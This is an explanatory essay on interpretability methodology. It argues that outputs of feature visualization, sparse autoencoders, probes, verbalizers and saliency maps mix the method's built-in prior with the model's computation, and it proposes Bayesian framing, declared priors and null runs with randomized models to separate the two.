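# How much of an interpretability output comes from the method's prior and how much from the model

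## Why an explanation can show the method instead of the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. Its methods produce pictures, scores, lists of features and, more recently, paragraphs of English. Each method also has built-in assumptions, for instance about what a sensible picture looks like or how many features can be active at once. The output therefore mixes what the network computes with the method's assumptions, and the output alone does not show which parts come from which.

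A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or numbers that stand for words, and does simple arithmetic on them in a series of layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit uses weights set during training to combine numbers from earlier in the network into one new number, its activation. In an image classifier, one unit in the last layer might be labeled "bell pepper" and have a high activation for photographs of bell peppers. The units in the middle layers have no labels, and much of interpretability involves finding out what raises their activations.

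### The bell pepper

Activation maximization constructs an input that makes a chosen unit respond strongly. The researcher freezes the network, starts from an image of random pixels, and repeatedly shifts each pixel's value slightly in whichever direction raises the unit's activation. This is gradient ascent on the input. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows the result for the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The final image activates the unit strongly and CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like high-frequency noise.

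So researchers add assumptions about images. They may add a regularizer, a penalty that favours certain outputs, such as smooth images. Something pepper-like then appears, though often as several pieces scattered over the frame. Or they may use a generative prior, which means they train a second network to generate realistic images and search only among the images it can generate. The resulting pictures have more natural colours and a realistic overall structure.

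CaffeNet may not be responsible for the shape of the pepper in the better picture. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network ever learned the whole vegetable or only local cues, such as shiny green skin, that help with classification. The scattered pieces suggest local cues, but they could also be a by-product of adjusting pixels separately, which makes it easy to add another patch of skin and hard to arrange an object. A generator removes that difficulty, but it learned to make images by rebuilding photographs from CaffeNet's activations, with an added reward for realism, so it could already produce coherent objects before the search for a pepper began. The picture alone therefore cannot show whether the pepper's shape came from CaffeNet or the generator. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) make the same point about learned priors in general, which give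 the most photorealistic images but leave it uncertain where the content came from.

The noise, too, comes partly from the method. A search without any penalty still has a kind of prior, because it treats every arrangement of pixels as equally likely, and nearly all arrangements look like noise. CaffeNet does respond to the noise, so the result is a fact about CaffeNet, but we learn little from it about how the network handles photographs.

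### What else these methods produce

The network that an explanation is about is the model under study. Five types of output matter here, and researchers make them as follows.

- For a synthesized image, they run activation maximization as above.
- For a reconstructed input, they record the activations that a real input produced and search for an input that produces the same ones (input inversion).
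- For a probe score, they train a small model, the probe, to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a film review is favourable, and report how often it is right.
- For a feature dictionary, they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries, or "features", from a learned list, with as little error as possible.
- For a verbal description, they train a language model, the verbalizer, to take in activations and write a text about them.

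The assumptions are harder to see outside of images. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) links each SAE design to an assumption about how the model under study arranges its concepts. Some designs suit concepts that a straight boundary can separate, while TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of internal dimensions. A concept that doesn't fit the design's assumption may never appear in the SAE's dictionary.

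Verbalizers have a less obvious source of assumptions in their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair the verbalizer with a second language model that turns its text back into activations, and train both so that these closely match the originals. Before this training, the verbalizer learns from example texts in which Claude guesses, from a passage alone, what a model reading it might have in mind. Anthropic has used such descriptions in pre-release audits of two of its models, according to its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

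### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The terms for this mixture come from Bayesian statistics, and a shopping list can illustrate them. Your flatmate has left a list with one smudged word, which is either "peas" or "pears". On past lists, your flatmate wrote "peas" nine times for every "pears", so before you look at the ink, the prior is 0.9 for peas and 0.1 for pears. The likelihoods are how often each word would produce a smudge of this shape, about 20% of the time for "peas" and 60% for "pears". Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.18 and 0.06, and rescaling these to sum to one gives the posterior, 0.75 for peas and 0.25 for pears.

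You buy peas, although on the ink alone pears was three times as likely. Someone who hears only "the list says peas" can't tell that the ink favoured pears. If rain had washed the word away entirely, you would still have bought peas, and with more confidence (0.9). A visitor who doesn't know your flatmate, and so starts from even odds, would read the same smudge as "pears".

In interpretability, the candidates are all the outputs a method could give. The prior is everything that makes some candidates more likely than others before anyone examines the model, whether a researcher stated it as a distribution or built it into the procedure, for example as a regularizer. The likelihood measures how well a candidate fits what the model does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating explanations in general this way, with a prior over the admissible explanations, a likelihood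 for the recorded activations given each explanation, and a posterior that stays spread out when the evidence doesn't distinguish among them. Most methods in use report only the top candidate, without its probability.

### Three faults that people confuse

When an explanation looks doubtful, critics tend to make whichever complaint comes to mind first. They use at least three different complaints, and each needs different evidence.

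Prior dependence means that the output changes when the prior changes and the model stays fixed. The visitor who reads "pears" is an example.

Run-to-run variation is change in the output when the model and prior stay the same, caused by the random numbers the procedure starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 features from the language model Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features had good interpretations, so someone reading only one dictionary would have had no warning that another run would produce different features.

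A falsehood is a wrong claim about the model or its input. In one of Anthropic's examples, a verbal description included the false claim that the text contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket". This is a confabulation, a specific claim that its source does not support. Anyone with the text can catch it, but a false claim about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no transcript to compare it with.

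Variation between runs is sometimes a sign that an explanation is false, but not always. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to balls. Repeated searches for images that activate it, with an added term that pushes the images apart, produce several different kinds of ball, all of them correct. Something similar may hold for many of the features that SAEs fail to reproduce. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. The average was about 75%, though with a much smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule than those used for Llama. Features that almost never recurred still lay within the same region of activation space from run to run, as if each run had divided that region along different directions. Removing these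 features damaged the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, so they are minor, but that does not mean they are artifacts of the method.

A viewer can also misinterpret a genuine example of what activates a unit by assuming it shows everything the unit responds to. One image for another unit in *Feature Visualization* contains eyes and downward curves, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. More varied images, some without eyes, suggest that it detects fur texture instead. The real photographs that activate the unit include one of a spoon with a dog-like colour and texture.

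*Dead Salmons* classifies the problems somewhat differently and adds non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well. The prior matters most in this case, because the method's assumptions determine which explanation it produces, and more runs or more data of the same kind will not help.

### Dependent but true, stable but empty

An output's appearance can come entirely from the prior and the output can still support a true claim. Nguyen and colleagues used a generative prior to synthesize images for which a captioning network would write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees, but no birds. Without the generator, they would presumably have been illegible. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch and gave the edited photo to the captioner. Its caption still mentioned a bird. This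 second test did not use the generator, so the claim that the network can caption a bird where there is none no longer depends on the prior.

When an output departs from what the method's prior makes likely, the departure probably comes from the model. For example, the same group trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the synthesized images came out in the swapped colours, even though the generator had learned to produce ordinary photographs.

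An explanation can be consistent and still come from the method rather than the model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with verbalizers for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, in which the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every example text. After the first stage of training, the verbalizer attached this sentence to every description it wrote, although the sentence had nothing to do with Qwen. The next stage, which rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, removed the sentence within 100 iterations, plausibly because a constant sentence uses up space and carries no information about the activation.

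That is only partly reassuring, because training on the model's activations removed constant content but not false content. When the researchers started instead from deliberately false example texts, the finished system reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one (68% of the variance against 70%), but under 1% of its claims were plausible, compared with only 7.6% for the normal system.

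### Contamination or language

Researchers disagree about the prior's role, and some see it as contamination. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" because the method expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images before any viewer interprets the result, and those terms may not fit that state. If so, researchers should use as weak a prior as possible and distrust the legible parts of an image, since those are the most likely to have come from the prior.

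The other view is that people need the prior to make sense of the model at all. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) build this into their definitions. They call an explanation interpretable to the extent that its images stay close to the distribution of natural images, and faithful to the extent that the images activate the feature. The guidance strength, beta, sets the weight of the feature's response relative to the prior. At zero, the method returns generic images that don't depend on the feature, while optimizing for activation alone drives the images towards noise. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) also treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines whose concepts differ. But they warn that naming a unit with a familiar word like "sentiment"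 invites readers to assume that the machine's concept is the human one, and they would rather coin new words.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the reader wants to know. If the question is how a unit behaves on photographs, a prior that favours photographs is part of the question, and calling it contamination seems wrong. But the same prior hides the answer if the reader wants to know what could activate the unit at all, including patterns that an attacker might construct. In both cases, the reader has to know how much the prior contributed. Even someone who regards the prior as a language for describing the model should want to know what the method would output if there were nothing to describe.

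### The order of work

The first step is to write down the method's prior, including unstated parts such as the starting image or the texts a verbalizer learned from. The next step is a null run, which repeats the method with the model's contribution removed, shuffled or randomized. If the null run yields much the same output as the real one, there is little reason to go further. *Dead Salmons* collects reports of probes, SAEs and other methods that gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human social situations in a dead salmon.

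To measure prior sensitivity, a researcher keeps the model fixed, changes the method's prior, and records how much of the output changes. Having the prior in writing helps, because otherwise it is unclear what the researcher changed.

The particular picture or sentence is worth arguing about only after the earlier steps. Those steps show how far the method can mislead, but a method that often misleads can still be right about one unit. Judging a single claim requires evidence that doesn't depend on the same prior, such as the photograph with the bird erased.

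## Writing the method's assumptions down as a prior

Most interpretability methods are described as search procedures, with no stated probability distribution. A procedure is easiest to translate into a prior when it includes a penalty, because the penalty already ranks the candidates independently of the model under study.

### From a penalty to a prior

Take activation maximization with a regularizer. Let x be a candidate image and s(x) the activation it produces in the chosen unit. R(x) is the penalty, for example the total difference between neighbouring pixels, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. The search looks for the image with the highest value of

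s(x) − λR(x)

The exponential function, exp, rises with its argument, so the image that wins on this score also wins on exp(s(x) − λR(x)). These new scores are all positive. Dividing each by their total, Z, makes them sum to one, which turns them into probabilities and leaves the winner unchanged:

π(x) = exp(s(x) − λR(x)) / Z

So the search returns the most probable image under π. Statisticians call this the mode, or the maximum a posteriori estimate. The exponential of a sum is a product, which gives

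π(x) ∝ exp(−λR(x)) × exp(s(x))

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". Only the second factor involves the model. If the unit gave the same response to every image, exp(−λR(x)) would be all that remained, so this factor is the prior, and exp(s(x)) stands in for the likelihood. Zhou and colleagues prove the equivalence in this form. It also puts a number on the prior's strength. If λR is 5 higher for one image than for another, the prior makes the first image about 148 times less likely (e to the power 5), and the unit has to respond to it by 5 more to make up the difference.

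A penalty can be read as a prior when the method reports a posterior mode, but this reading can fail when it reports a posterior average. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, show that, contrary to common belief, a search combining squared error with a penalty may be computing a posterior average under a different prior. In an example from Liu (2026), *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, a signal is −1 or +1 with equal odds, and an observer sees it with random noise added. The posterior average can be 0.5, a value the signal never takes. A penalized search can reproduce these averages exactly, but its penalty is lowest at zero, so reading it as a prior would make zero the most likely signal, even though zero never occurs. Liu also proves that, for any prior confined to a bounded region (other than a single point),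 the same penalty cannot give the right averages at two different noise levels. One should therefore check that a method reports a mode before reading its penalty as a prior.

### The closest distribution that activates the unit

A generative prior needs no translation, since it is already a distribution, p. The remaining question is how to bring in the model. Zhou and colleagues look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while its images reach a chosen average activation, m. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

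KL(q‖p) = the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images x drawn from q

It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. It is infinite if q can produce images that have zero probability under p.

The answer has the form

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

where β is the guidance strength and Z(β) again makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take any other distribution q and write A(q) for its average activation. Substituting the formula for q_β into the definition of the divergence gives

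KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − βA(q) + log Z(β)

The left side can't be negative, so KL(q‖p) is at least βA(q) − log Z(β). Any q that meets the target has A(q) of at least m, so its KL(q‖p) is at least βm − log Z(β). When β is set so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m, q_β lies at this minimum distance from p, and every other distribution that meets the target lies further away.

Statisticians call q_β an exponential tilt of p. The average activation under q_β increases with β, at a rate equal to the variance of the activation under q_β. The target therefore determines β, and a computer can find it by trial and correction. If images from p already reach the target on average, β is zero and q_β equals p.

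A made-up example with only three possible images illustrates the tilt. The prior gives a street scene a probability of 90%, a green pepper 9.9% and coloured noise 0.1%. Their activations are 0, 2 and 5, respectively.

| β | Street | Pepper | Noise | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 51% | 41% | 8% | 1.24 |
| 1.3 | 31% | 46% | 23% | 2.07 |
| 2 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 4.27 |

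The unit's activations are the same in every row. A method that outputs only the most probable image would return the street at β = 1, the pepper at β = 1.3 and the noise at β = 2.

### One winner, typical samples or a cutoff

With three images, the most probable one is at least fairly common, but with thousands of pixels it may be nothing like a typical sample. If each pixel in a grey image varies independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve, the most probable image is a plain grey rectangle, but every sample looks like television static. For 1,000 such pixels, a bound from Zhou and colleagues puts the chance that a sample falls within half the usual distance of the plain rectangle below 1 in 10^61. Activation maximization returns the most probable image, so its output can be unrepresentative even of the distribution that the method implies.

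The optimized image also doesn't determine that distribution. Multiplying s(x) − λR(x) by ten doesn't change which image scores highest, but it concentrates samples from the corresponding distribution much more tightly around that image. A single optimized image therefore gives no information about how much the output could vary.

Researchers also use a hard threshold, keeping only the images whose activation exceeds some value, roughly as when someone searches a dataset for a unit's strongest examples. The result is the prior restricted to those images. Zhou and colleagues object to this for two main reasons. First, thresholded samples tend to cluster just above the cutoff, so a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them. Second, at the same average activation, the tilt is always at least as close to the prior, because the thresholded distribution is one of the candidates in the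 derivation above and the tilt is the closest of them. In a two-dimensional toy problem with the average activation set to 7, they measured each distribution's total variation distance from the prior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event. It was 0.62 for the threshold and 0.51 for the tilt.

They also show that the KL divergence between two thresholded distributions becomes infinite as soon as the cutoff rises past any image that the prior allows. The total variation distance between them, however, is just the share of images that drop out, which is small when the change in cutoff is small.

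A distribution that is closer to the prior isn't necessarily more informative. In the three-image example, a cutoff at 1 leaves 99% peppers and 1% noise, with an average activation of 2.03. The tilt at β = 1.3 has almost the same average and is closer to the prior (a divergence of 1.62 against 2.30), but it includes 31% streets, which don't activate the unit. Someone trying to work out what the unit detects would probably prefer the cutoff. The tilt can include so many streets because it guarantees only an average activation, which a few extreme images can raise a lot.

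### Probes, realistic inputs and language models

The same algebra covers methods that don't produce images. People usually train probes, for instance, with a penalty on the squared weights. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) explains that a penalty of ½λ times the sum of squared weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior on each weight, with mean zero and variance 1/λ. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, corresponds to a Laplace prior, as a table in *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) shows. This prior has a sharp peak at zero, so the posterior mode often sets many weights to exactly zero. Sparse autoencoders often use the same penalty on their features' activations.

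The value of λ alone doesn't show how much such a prior matters. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* that a prior's influence depends on the data. In the simplest case, estimating one average from n measurements with a variance of 1, the prior's share of the estimate is λ/(λ + n). With λ = 10, that share is half for 10 measurements and 1% for 990.

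A manifold constraint allows only inputs that resemble real data. As a prior, it gives every other input zero probability, and multiplying by exp(βs(x)) leaves that at zero however strongly the unit responds. A large enough activation can therefore outweigh a smoothness penalty but not a manifold constraint. If the input that activates the unit most lies outside the permitted set, raising the guidance strength won't reveal it. The same is true when the method uses a generator that can't produce that input.

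Language models bring in the tilt through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, so that training maximizes

the average reward r − γ KL(π‖π_ref)

over possible models π. By the identity used above, this equals a constant minus γ KL(π‖π\*), where π\*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/γ). The best possible model is therefore π\* itself, the reference model tilted by the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with calculus. Many papers write β for the penalty weight γ, which makes their β the reciprocal of the guidance strength.

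*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The paper shows that without the penalty, the optimal model writes only the highest-scoring text. If a developer trains a verbalizer with this penalty, the verbalizer's prior is the model it started from, including whatever that model learned from its example texts.

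The tilt describes the optimum of the objective, but in actual training a limited model may instead satisfy the objective by collapsing onto a few outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested language models that choose each word from the previous one alone, on a task where an output is either valid or not. With a weak penalty (0.02), 99.6% of the outputs were valid, but the trained models had lost most of their variety. Their total variation distance from the target distribution averaged 0.70, although models of the same kind could have come within 0.36.

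Picking the best of several draws also resembles a tilt. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions about the model and the reward, that taking the highest-reward text of N samples from the reference model approaches the same optimum. By analogy, showing a unit's single strongest example from a million photographs applies a stronger tilt than showing its strongest from a thousand. Dataset size therefore acts as a guidance strength, though few people report it as one.

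### The guidance strength has no natural unit

The main weakness of this analogy is that an activation is not a log-likelihood. The likelihoods for the smudged word on the shopping list were frequencies that someone could in principle have counted, but an activation of 5 is not the logarithm of any frequency. If we exponentiate it, we assume that each extra unit of activation multiplies the support for an image by e, and nothing in the network justifies that number.

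In many networks, a unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, whichever is larger. If you double such a unit's incoming weights and its constant, and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. But the unit's activations are now twice as large, so a researcher who keeps β at 1 gets the result that β = 2 gave before the rescaling. In the three-image example, the share of noise rises from 8% to 78%.

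The tilted distribution depends on more than the reward's scale. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that any increasing transformation of a reward keeps the ranking of the outputs but changes the tilted distribution. Suppose people prefer one answer to a reference answer 99% of the time and a second answer 99.9% of the time. If the reward is the raw log-odds score from a standard preference model, the tilt multiplies the second answer's odds against the first by about ten. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the tilt multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue for the logarithm because only it makes the tilted distribution a true posterior, the distribution of answers given that the answer is good.

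β has a natural value when s(x) is the logarithm of a probability that a classifier outputs. If that probability is for the label "bell pepper", setting β to 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating on the event that the classifier's label is bell pepper. For a unit in a middle layer, there is usually no such event. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing the classifier's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, gave better-looking images, but β has no natural value for raw scores.

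Statisticians face the same problem in generalized Bayesian inference, which replaces the likelihood with some measure of misfit. They must choose a number called the learning rate, which does the same job as β. *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) calls the choice crucial, since the misfit and the prior "can be on entirely different scales". There are several procedures for choosing the rate, and they disagree. In one test in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), one procedure's 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while another procedure tended to choose too large a rate, so its intervals missed the true value too often. The researchers could check this because they knew the true value, whereas a hidden unit has no true image to check against.

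So the balance between model and prior is partly someone's choice, and the best remedy is to report it in a form others can compare. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that varying the penalty weight traces out the highest reward available at each KL divergence from the reference model. The same curve can be drawn for an activation. Doubling the activations and halving β doesn't change the tilted distribution or its divergence from the prior. A statement such as "average activation two standard deviations above normal, at a divergence of 2" therefore keeps its meaning after rescaling, while "β = 1" does not. Other transformations of the activation can still change the result, so the report should also specify the exact score.

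### Priors that nobody writes as penalties

The default recipe in *Feature Visualization* lists no penalty term, but its images don't look like the noise that an unrestricted search produces, because all of its prior is in the procedure. The search starts from random noise and takes 2,560 steps. Before each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again, so only patterns that survive small movements keep growing. The effect of these movements is hard to write as a factor like exp(−λR(x)), because which patterns survive also depends on the network.

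The recipe also describes the image as a sum of waves of different widths (a Fourier parametrization) and adjusts their strengths instead of adjusting pixels, after scaling them so that fine detail doesn't dominate. It treats colours similarly, using correlations that Olah and colleagues measured in the training photographs. The best images are the same in either description, but the new one changes which of many good images the search reaches first, and the results look quite different. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Their searches seemed to keep improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that the searches behind the published images had not converged.

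Stopping training early is a prior in favour of the starting point. Suppose a probe has a single weight whose best value is 1, and training starts from 0 and closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. After ten steps the weight is about 0.65. A squared penalty of the right size would give the same value after unlimited training. A paper would report that penalty in its methods section, but it may not report early stopping as an assumption.

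Other hidden priors come from the generators and prompts a method uses. A generator tends to produce the subjects, styles and camera angles of the photographs it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues note that if a person steers the generator with text prompts, the method can show only what some prompt can produce, which may exclude patterns that have no name. When the method produces written explanations, an instruction to "describe the concept this feature detects in one short phrase" presupposes that there is one concept and that it fits in a phrase. A feature that responds to two unrelated things will probably get a phrase about one of them, or a vague phrase that covers both.

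### Why a flat prior is not neutral

It would be convenient to avoid all this by treating every output as equally likely. But "equally likely" depends on how one describes the outputs. Image files typically store a pixel's brightness as a number x between 0 and 1, and the light that the screen emits is roughly u = x². Suppose every x is equally likely. The probability of a small range has to be the same in both descriptions, so the density for u is the density for x multiplied by the rate at which x changes with u:

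density of u = 1 × dx/du = 1/(2√u)

This is far from flat. Half of all pixels emit less than a quarter of the full light, whereas a flat prior on the light itself would put only a quarter of them there. For an image of 100 pixels, the probability that every pixel is that dark differs by a factor of about 10^30 between the two "neutral" priors.

The most probable value can change too. Suppose that, after seeing the evidence, the density for x is 6x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.5, a mid-grey. The same conversion gives a density of 3(1 − √u) for the light, which peaks at u = 0, or black. Both formulas describe the same beliefs and give the same probability to any range of shades, but someone who reports only the mode would answer "grey" or "black" depending on the file format.

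Statisticians have argued about this for a century. *Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood* (2008) traces the observation to Ronald Fisher in 1922 and describes the best-known response, Harold Jeffreys's rule for building a prior that comes out the same in every description. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* says the usual mode depends on "the whim of the person making the estimate" and repairs it by measuring density against a fixed notion of distance. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) calls the problem subtle and says it disappears once someone divides the possibilities into meaningful steps. For images, each repair replaces the choice of description with another choice, such as which distance between images to use, or whether the steps should be equal in stored brightness or in emitted light.

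How much this matters depends on the change of description. Moving from pixels to waves stretches every region of image space by the same factor, so the mode stays in place. A generator maps large regions of its internal codes to some kinds of picture and small regions to others. Treating all codes as equally likely therefore strongly favors some images over others, even though the search has no penalty and looks neutral.

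### What to declare

A reader can judge a method's prior only if the person who ran it states the following.

1. **The possible outputs.** Which images, texts, weights or features could the method have returned, which did it rule out, and in what coordinates did it search?
2. **The stated prior.** Give each penalty with its formula and weight. For a generator or language model, give its name, its training data and any example texts.
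3. **The score.** Name the layer and unit, and say whether the score is a raw activation, a probability or a logarithm, and how anyone rescaled it.
4. **The balance.** Give the guidance strength and how someone chose it, the average activation it achieved and, where possible, the KL divergence from the prior. If someone chose it because the results looked good, that person's taste is part of the prior.
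5. **The kind of summary.** Is the output a mode, a typical sample, an average or the best of N? Give N, and mention any results that a person discarded.
6. **The search.** Record the starting point, the number and size of the steps, the stopping rule and any shifts, rotations or blurring.
7. **The wording.** Print every prompt in full, including instructions about length and format.

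## Running the method with the model removed or randomized

You can't determine how strongly a method's prior shapes the output from a description of the prior alone, even a complete one. The parts of the prior interact, and some, such as the small random shifts of the image during a search, have no formula. A null run shows their combined effect by repeating the whole procedure with only the model's contribution removed.

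### What to take away

Researchers can take the model away in several ways, which leave different things in place.

| Null run | What the researcher does | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | Sets the guidance strength to zero, or samples directly from the generator | Only the method's prior |
| Random weights | Replaces all the model's weights with random numbers | The prior, the model's architecture and the inputs |
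| Random layers | Randomizes the layers one after another from the output backwards, or one at a time | The same, plus whatever the untouched layers learned |
| Shuffled activations | Pairs each input with the activations of a different input | The prior and the typical size and spread of the activations |
| Shuffled labels | Permutes the labels before training a probe, or before training the model itself | The inputs and the fitting procedure |
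| Another trained model | Runs the method on a model that learned a different task | The prior and whatever training tends to produce on any task |

Sampling from the prior alone shows what the method would output with no information from the model. This is the cleanest of these tests, but many methods can't run without a model, so researchers usually run them on one with random weights instead.

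A shuffled control can be too easy to beat. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) tested whether probes could read individual terms of an equation from the activations of networks trained to solve physics equations. Shuffling each term's values among the points in space and time would have been a weak control, because every quantity they looked at beat that null easily. These quantities vary smoothly, and so do the activations of any network of this kind, even an untrained one, so the two correlate to some extent by default. Shuffling destroys the quantities' smoothness, leaving values that almost nothing can predict.

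Patil and colleagues therefore compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of how shock waves form, a probe on the trained network explained 66% of the variance in the diffusion term. The figure was below 8% for 95% of the networks not trained on this equation. This is much better evidence, because the comparison networks were smooth too.

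In other cases a shuffle is the harder test. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines a direction in a language model's activations that should encode which answer option a cue pointed to. One null is a random direction with the same statistics as real activations, which tests whether any typical perturbation would change the model's readout. The other refits the direction after shuffling the options, which tests whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without information about the cue. The shuffle was the stricter null, and it was the one that discriminated.

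The best null therefore depends on the claim. A good one removes only what the claim is about and keeps everything else that could produce the result.

### Saliency maps from random networks

The best-known null runs in interpretability concern saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for a model's decision. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backprop computes nearly the same thing but sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the layers, and its maps look cleaner. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the image's pixel values, and integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between those values and a blank image's.

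In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started with Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers, working backwards from the output through 17 blocks of layers until no trained weights remained. At each stage they computed new saliency maps for the same photographs and compared them with those from the trained network. They also randomized single layers on their own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing.

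In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues permuted the labels of the training images and trained networks on the result. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorizing them, but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a saliency map looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be showing how images relate to their labels. In their example of CT scans, an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are randomly assigned doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

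The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both experiments. Guided Backprop and its combination with GradCAM did not change, no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Someone debugging a classifier with these maps would therefore see the same picture whether or not the classifier had learned anything. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backprop maps changed visibly but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

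For gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the sign of each pixel's value. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still recognizable after several blocks of randomization, and the pixels' absolute values still correlated with those in the original maps. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so which pixels counted for or against the classification had become arbitrary.

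The bird remains visible because these methods multiply by the image. If a digit sits on a background of zeros, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the network computes. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors, with no network involved, and found that the image dominated the product.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the detector's output, and Guided Backprop's were among the closest. A tiny network with one random 3×3 filter suggests why. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. The same units are active across a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but the pattern changes at an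 edge, so the edge appears in the map. These edges come from the photograph and the convolutional structure, without any learning.

### The architecture is a prior too

Randomizing a network's weights removes what it learned but keeps its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) showed how much an architecture can contribute. The researchers used a convolutional network that turns a fixed block of random numbers into an image. Its two million weights started out random, and it had never processed a photograph. They chose a target image and adjusted the weights by gradient descent until the network's output matched it.

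The network has enough weights to eventually reproduce almost any image, including noise, but it reproduces some images much sooner than others. Photographs took far fewer steps than white noise, and adding noise to a photograph made only a modest difference. When the researchers scrambled a photograph's pixels, the network became slow again, although the colours were exactly the same. The architecture must therefore make it easier to reproduce pixels arranged as they are in photographs.

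Stopping early turns this difference in speed into a prior, much as it did for the probe with a single weight. Given a badly compressed picture as its target, the network had recovered most of the picture without the blocky artifacts after 2,400 steps, but had copied the artifacts too by 50,000. On a standard set of noisy colour images, the method scored 29.22 decibels after 1,800 steps (higher is better). With averaging over late steps and two runs, it scored 31.00, compared with 31.42 for a popular hand-designed method.

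Later work explained part of this. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) proves, for a simplified network, that early stopping removes noise from natural images. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) treats the architecture as a Bayesian prior and works out how it makes parts of the output image vary together.

In a null run, a method that uses a convolutional generator may produce natural-looking images even if neither the generator nor the model under study has learned anything. If the model under study is also convolutional, its architecture can still affect the output after its weights are randomized. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a saliency map that doesn't depend on the weights may still be informative about the architecture, but they would use it only where knowing the architecture is enough. Most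 people who look at a saliency map want to know what the network learned.

### Counting how often a null does as well

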